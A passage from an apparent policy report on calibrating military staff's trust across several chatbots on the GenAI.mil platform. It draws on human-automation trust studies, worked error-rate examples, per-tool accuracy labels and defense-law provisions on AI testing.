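The lessons would also go out of date quickly. A section could spend months counting one model's errors, and then the vendor could replace the model. Someone who still trusted the old count, like the analyst who kept checking dates after Claude was gone, might then be worse off than a colleague who had never seen it.

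Much of what people need to learn does not depend on the model. A course can teach general checking habits once, including writing down which tool made an error. The part that depends on the model is a short list of facts about each tool, such as its error rate on the section's main tasks, what it searches by default and which requests it refuses.

Staff can update those facts without repeating the course. After a model change, someone could test the new version on 20 of the old questions and run a longer test if it gets two or more wrong. If accuracy had fallen from 95 to 85 percent, the short test would catch the drop about 82 percent of the time. If accuracy were still 95 percent, it would raise a false alarm about 26 percent of the time. The section has to know that the model has changed, and vendors don't always make that obvious.

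One person could keep the record for the whole section. The Army's doctrine writers plan to train an AI "master gunner," an expert user who helps colleagues, in each of their divisions, according to MilitarySpot's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*. Record-keeping would suit that job, though the Army's plan doesn't appear to include it.

Central testing would save even more time, since thousands of sections wouldn't each have to test the same three tools. A separate part of the 2026 defense law requires a team to develop department-wide standards for the performance and testing of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If the team published results by tool and task, each unit would only have to keep records on work unique to it.

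### Why surveys can't show that the training worked

A study of Army aviators suggests that how much trainees say they trust each tool may not predict well what they will do, although asking them before and after a course is the easiest way to evaluate it.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 aviators manage four jobs at once in a flight simulation. The aviators could switch on automation for any job whenever they liked, or when the screen prompted them. They did four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with 90 percent, and completed a trust questionnaire after each trial. Neither these ratings nor their general tendency to trust technology predicted how long they left the automation on. They also used it about as much at 70 percent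 reliability as at 90 percent.

The task mattered much more. Aviators switched on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 for target tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

These results do not prove that trust is irrelevant. With 17 people, a simple correlation between trust and use would have to reach about 0.48, which is fairly strong, to be statistically significant. The aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability in such short trials. They also answered each questionnaire about the automation as a whole, but decided whether to use it separately for each job.

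A study with more specific questions did find a link between reported trust and behavior. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct simulated rescue drones using suggested flight paths. Participants could inspect a suggestion, accept one without inspecting it or reject the whole list, and could update a trust rating at any time. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved as if they trusted the system. Ratings may therefore be informative when people give them during the task and about the advice they are considering, so "How much do you trust this paragraph number from Grok?" is a better question than "How much do you trust AI?"

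In a follow-up study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 novices flew missions in an F-16 simulator. They decided whether radar signals came from real targets or decoys, using recommendations from a system that was sometimes misleading. They could check the underlying sensor data before deciding, and afterward they learned whether they had been right. The researchers recorded how often they followed the recommendations. A chatbot course could use the same design, with trainees able to check a regulation instead of sensor data.

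The course would have to record behavior separately for each tool. Suppose trainees checked 30 percent of every tool's answers before the course and 60 percent after it. They would catch more errors, but they would have learned general caution. If they instead went from 30 percent to 10 percent for an accurate tool and to 100 percent for a weak one, they would have learned to tell the two apart. The total number of checks could be about the same in both cases, so it might not reveal the difference.

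Evaluators should also plant known errors in an exercise a few weeks after the training, because people check more carefully right after a lesson on checking. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness WARP Act* (2026), a bill proposed in June, would provide for research that might include controlled experiments on how well personnel perform with and without AI. To test whether training keeps trust specific to each tool, such an experiment would need people who use more than one tool, including some who haven't had the training.

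## Can labels and interface design keep trust specific to each tool?

A label beside each chatbot answer could show staff which model wrote it and how often that model is wrong on the task. Staff would see the label every time they use the chatbot, whereas they take a training course only once. Experiments suggest that this kind of design can change which tools people trust, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they do.

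### One voice or four

In the most direct experiment, a smart-home study by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. They could move the sliders themselves or hand a room over to the automation. Half of the students had one voice assistant for all four rooms, while the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it worked 60 percent of the time in the living room but stayed perfect in the other three.

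Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after the first 12 rounds and again at the end. The table also gives the share of rounds in which they handed a room over:

| | One assistant, before | One assistant, after | Four assistants, before | Four assistants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms, on average | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
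| Living room handed over | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Other rooms handed over, on average | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four assistants, students' trust fell significantly only for the living room; the drops for the other rooms were small and not statistically significant. With one assistant, trust changed for every room, but it rose for the three good ones instead of being pulled down. Lopez and colleagues had not expected this rise, but they still count it as system-wide trust because opinions of the good rooms changed although their automation had not.

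However, trust may have been better calibrated among the students with one assistant. They finally rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad one, while the students with four assistants rated them only 18 points above it. The good rooms had never failed, so a rating of 42 was hard to justify. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students with one assistant may have been correcting initial ratings that were too low. Separate assistants kept the living room's failures from affecting opinions of the other rooms, but they may also have discouraged useful comparisons between rooms.

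The number of voices did not significantly change how students used the automation. On average, as the table shows, only the students with one assistant handed over the good rooms more often, but individual students varied so much that this could be chance. A larger study might find a real effect.

The students also had an easier job than an officer on GenAI.mil. Whenever they used an assistant, it named the room and reported whether it had succeeded. A chatbot that invents a paragraph number doesn't report the mistake. The students also had no deadline and could do everything by hand. Lopez and colleagues suggest that this freedom may help people judge each part separately, because many studies that found system-wide trust imposed time pressure or extra tasks. An officer has that freedom on a quiet day but not when a deadline is close.

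### Names, versions and distinct looks

The simplest label shows the tool, model and version with every answer, such as "ChatGPT Mil, GPT-5.4 Terra." Ideally, the label would stay with the text when the officer pastes it into a transportation request. A colleague who later finds a wrong paragraph number could then trace the error to a particular model instead of blaming "GenAI" in general.

Labels would also help people credit successes to the right tool. In May, the department testified to Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks, work that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months (Military Times, 2026). Gemini was the only chatbot on the platform at the time, but a reader today could take this as a reason to trust ChatGPT Mil and Grok as well.

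No published experiment appears to have tested whether naming the model on each answer helps people judge several chatbots separately. These labels could easily fail, because staff may stop noticing small print that appears on every answer. Those who do notice may assume that a higher version number means better answers, although GPT-6 Astra guessed less than its predecessor but did worse on office tasks. Someone who has never checked the military version of a chatbot may also trust it because of its famous brand name.

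Designers could also give each tool a distinct look, but different colors and shapes did not prevent system-wide trust in the drones in the 2018 experiment. Lopez and colleagues think the design has to make people see the parts as fundamentally different. Three chat windows with different colors and logos are probably more like those drones than like four assistants with their own voices.

A vendor could also give each chatbot a humanlike personality, but this might make overreliance worse. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, more people ended up giving an AI every problem when it had a name and other humanlike features. In Ross's experiment, a reliable aid raised trust in an unreliable one mainly when participants thought both were human.

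### Accuracy figures

A label with an accuracy figure at least describes what the officer needs to know, provided the figure is for the right task. In this invented example, the average comes from equal numbers of both tasks:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries without an error | 96% | 88% |
| Correct paragraph numbers | 76% | 88% |
| Average | 86% | 88% |

The separate figures support using A for summaries and B for paragraph numbers. A's summaries are wrong less often than the earlier break-even point of about 8 percent, so the officer can accept them without checking. B is better for paragraph numbers, but the officer should still check each one. An officer who saw only the averages would make the worse choice of using B for everything and checking all its work.

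Even good figures may change people's opinions more than they change people's performance, as in Shaw's drone experiment, so a label should include an instruction as well as a number.

### Stated confidence

A tool could also display a confidence level with each answer. This could be more useful than an average because it might show the officer which answers to check, but people don't rely on the displayed confidence alone.

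In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 simulated patients. The doctors chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and could then change their minds. The researchers had set the AI's confidence to match its accuracy. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

The researchers looked at cases in which a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust in it switched to its diagnosis 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for doctors with lower trust. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for doctors with higher trust. The doctors' overall opinion of the AI seems to have mattered even when they saw an accurate confidence figure. The researchers recruited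 only 20 doctors per condition and did not assign their levels of trust, so other differences between doctors may explain part of the result.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the software adapt to each person's trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance.

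GenAI.mil could do the same for each tool, so that an officer who trusted Gemini highly and Grok very little would see counterarguments from Gemini and supporting reasons from Grok. But the software in the study relied on trust ratings that participants entered after every problem, and few staff would keep doing that at work. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behavior instead, but the estimates weren't accurate enough. The software would also need to know how accurate each tool was, because high trust in an excellent tool doesn't need correcting.

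Stated confidence can cause trust in one tool to carry over to another. Suppose Tool A is right on 90 of every 100 answers it marks "90 percent confident," but Tool B is right on only 70. An officer who learned from Tool A what "90 percent confident" means will trust Tool B too much. Tools should therefore share a confidence scale only if someone has tested how often each one is right at each level of the scale.

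### Guardrail notices and side-by-side answers

A notice about guardrails could stop the officer from mistaking a refusal for a judgment about accuracy. If a filter blocks a request, the tool could display "This tool does not answer questions about explosives" and suggest another source. It should use different wording when it has searched the regulation and found nothing. The platform operator can list the filters it controls, but it can't fully list the refusals a model learned in training, because those depend on how a user words the question.

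Rules that apply to every tool belong on the platform's front page. Military Times reports that Navy guidance allows controlled unclassified information on GenAI.mil but prohibits personally identifiable information and protected health information. Repeating these rules on the labels of all three tools would make the differences between the tools harder to find.

The platform could also show answers from two tools side by side, each under its own name. The officer would see differences that are easy to miss when using one chatbot at a time. But two matching answers may look like proof, even though leading models share many errors. An officer who prefers one tool may also read its answer first and judge the other against it.

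The interface could avoid this by hiding the tools' names until the officer has checked both answers against the regulation. It would then show which tool wrote each answer and add the result to that tool's record. This would take too long for everyday questions, but it would work for the sample of answers a section has already decided to check.

### When software picks the model

Some products use automatic routing, in which software chooses a model for each question. It may send easy questions to a fast, cheap model and harder ones to a slower, more capable one. If users can't see which model answered, they can't base their trust on that model's record.

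Suppose a router sends 70 of the officer's 100 questions to a model that is right 96 percent of the time and 30 to one that is right 80 percent of the time. On average, the officer gets 8.8 wrong answers. With 5 minutes for a check and 60 for a missed error, the options compare as follows:

| What the officer does | Checks | Errors missed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 8.8 | 528 minutes |
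| Checks every answer | 100 | 0 | 500 minutes |
| Checks only the weaker model's answers | 30 | 2.8 | 318 minutes |

The last option is possible only if the interface names the model. Without that, the officer loses about three extra hours per 100 questions.

An officer can still learn how accurate the router is overall, as long as it keeps dividing questions the same way. If the vendor cut costs by sending 60 of every 100 questions to the weaker model instead of 30, errors would rise from 8.8 to 13.6 per 100. Neither model would have changed, and an officer who looked only at the screen would have no reason to start checking more answers.

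Software that routes each task to a model could improve accuracy if it reliably chose the best one, since staff would no longer have to learn how the models differ. But the software may optimize for something other than accuracy. A federal official told FedScoop that "best" can refer to cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias.

GenAI.mil already has something similar within one tool, since the name of Grok's Auto mode suggests that software decides how much the model reasons before answering. If reasoning makes the government version refuse more often, as it did with the public Grok 4.1 Fast, an officer using Auto mode could get an answer one day and a refusal the next without knowing why. Showing which mode produced each answer would help.

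### Security approval mistaken for accuracy

Each tool's Impact Level 5 grade covers how securely its environment handles data, but staff could mistake it for a promise of accuracy. The summary of Defense One's launch story, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described ChatGPT as joining a list of "approved" tools after months of security testing. A busy reader may remember the approval and the testing but forget that the tests concerned security. OpenAI's own announcement could also add to this confusion, because it listed safeguards for the models' robustness under a heading about being "securely built."

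The web address may have a similar effect. Staff are used to finding regulations on official military sites, where the text is authoritative because an office has issued it. A chatbot's answer about a regulation can now appear on a military site too, but no office has approved that answer.

No experiment appears to have measured whether an official endorsement makes people trust a chatbot's answers more. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, told FedScoop that they hoped their platform, USAi, would help federal workers trust AI models. One of them, Zach Whitman, said that public tools can make people afraid to work with sensitive material. Staff have good reason to trust a government platform more with their data, but that is not a reason to trust the paragraph numbers in its answers.

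USAi checks more than security before it makes a model available. Evaluators test whether the model produces harmful content such as hate speech, how well it answers questions and how well it withstands attempts to break it. Passing these tests is some evidence of quality, but a user who sees only that a model is on the list can't tell whether it makes errors 2 percent or 20 percent of the time on a given task.

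### A sample label

This label is for summarizing documents. All its names, dates and figures are invented:

| Tool A: document summaries | |
|---|---|
| Model | Model 4.2, in use since October 12 |
| What to check | Find every deadline and requirement in the original document |
| Summaries with a false statement | 12 of 200 (probably 3 to 10 in 100) |
| Summaries missing a deadline or requirement | 30 of 200 (probably 11 to 21 in 100) |
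| Test | Department staff, October 20, documents of up to 20 pages |
| Not tested | Longer documents, scanned pages, questions about regulations |
| Data | You may enter controlled unclassified information. This approval does not cover accuracy. |

The two kinds of error need separate lines because the officer checks for them differently. The officer can catch a false statement by comparing the summary's claims with the document. To catch a missing deadline, they have to read the whole document, which removes much of the benefit of a summary. In this example, an officer can use Tool A to decide which documents to read, but not to find out everything an order requires.

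The probable ranges show how much readers can conclude from 200 summaries. If 16 of Tool B's summaries contained a false statement instead of 12, the officer would have no good reason to prefer A. Without the ranges, many readers would probably rank the tools anyway.

Few people will read a seven-line label beside every answer. The label could show only the instruction and the model's name, with the rest one click away. When the vendor replaces the model, the old figures should disappear and the label should read "Not yet tested on this task." Leaving the old figures up would encourage the officer to trust the new model because of the old one's record.

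### Where the figures would come from

If grading a summary takes 15 minutes, grading 200 summaries from each of three tools takes 150 hours. That is far more than one logistics section can spare, but it is very little for a department whose platform had two million users in a week. Graders would have to repeat the work every time a vendor replaced a model.

Congress has already required some central testing. The 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025, told the department to set up a team for assessing AI models by June 1, 2026, under its chief digital and AI officer (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). By January 1, 2027, the department must also name organizations with expertise in particular fields to lead on AI applications. A logistics organization could, for example, decide what counts as a correct answer about transportation.

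The team then has until June 1, 2027, to finish an assessment framework with performance standards and testing procedures. The department must use it to assess all "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year and supports military operations or ordinary functions such as administration. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. The tools on GenAI.mil easily exceed 500 users a year and probably meet the rest of the definition.

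The law ties assessment levels to the risk of each use, which could lead to separate figures for each task. But it requires only briefings to Congress on the work's progress, so the department could comply without showing the officer an error rate.

Another part of the same act covers intelligence agencies, some of which belong to the Defense Department. According to Lawfare, Section 6602 requires each agency to track how effective and trustworthy its AI systems are, and Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses.

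A proposal for 2027 comes closer to a label. The May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for a registry of the version history and performance of AI systems on platforms shared across the department. GenAI.mil is such a platform, and a public extract from the registry could fill in much of the sample label. However, the draft's main goal is to make new AI systems available within 30 days of their public release. The measurements it requires cover how long evaluation and deployment take, and its annual reports to Congress would cover progress toward that goal. Staff could end up with more frequent model changes and no new information about accuracy.

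The draft also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Sorting reports by tool and version could reveal typical failures, although a wrong paragraph number may not count as an incident. Even if it did, calculating an error rate from the reports would also require knowing how often people used each tool and how many errors they noticed.

The proposal is not yet law. MeriTalk reported that the committee approved its bill, including the deployment framework, on June 4 by 44 votes to 12. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a text, so the registry could change or be dropped.

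Vendors could supply figures too, and they know best when a model has changed. But their published scores are for public models, and each company has an incentive to choose tests it does well on. The department could require task-specific tests of the military versions in its contracts. A bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in October would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

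USAi may be the quickest source of evaluation results. GSA says the USAi console includes model evaluations to help users choose, and FedTech (2025) describes measures of performance, safety and suitability for an agency's own uses. GSA has offered the service to the Defense Department. In March, NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, announced that its AI center would work with GSA on methods for testing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterward. The 2026 defense law requires procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so the department could adopt GSA's results instead of repeating every test.

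Testers would still need to check USAi results on GenAI.mil itself, because the same model can behave differently in another tool. If the USAi result was 95 percent, they could run a sample of the same questions through Gemini for Government and publish the new result, with the USAi figure as background.

### One interface or several

The strongest case for a uniform interface is that it saves training time and makes vendors easier to replace. If each of two million users needed ten minutes to learn a second layout, the department would lose about 333,000 hours of work. A department official told DefenseScoop that the platform's architecture is meant to make replacing a vendor easier. Users who had built months of work around Claude would have found it easier to switch in the spring if their prompts and files had carried over to its replacements. USAi already offers several vendors' models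 through a single chatbot.

A uniform interface could also make comparisons fairer by focusing staff on the tools' answers. If one tool has a clearer layout, staff may prefer it for reasons unrelated to its answers.

People could stop noticing which model they are using, as Maven's users may have done when the model behind their platform changed. In the earlier worked example, an officer who treated a weak tool like a strong one lost 15 hours per 100 answers. Learning a second layout for ten minutes would be worthwhile if it prevented that loss, but the smart-home study is weak evidence that it would.

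That study also suggests that people don't need separate interfaces to tell the good parts of a system from the bad. The students with one assistant distinguished the living room from the other rooms very clearly. They heard the same voice every time, but it named the room that had failed. Both groups heard the room's name, so the study can't show how much the naming helped.

A defense department could use the same layout in every tool for typing questions, attaching files and opening cited documents. Each tool could also show its model's name and task record in the same prominent place, which would make the tools easier to compare. When a vendor changes the model, the screen should look different until the user acknowledges the change, even if every button stays where it was.
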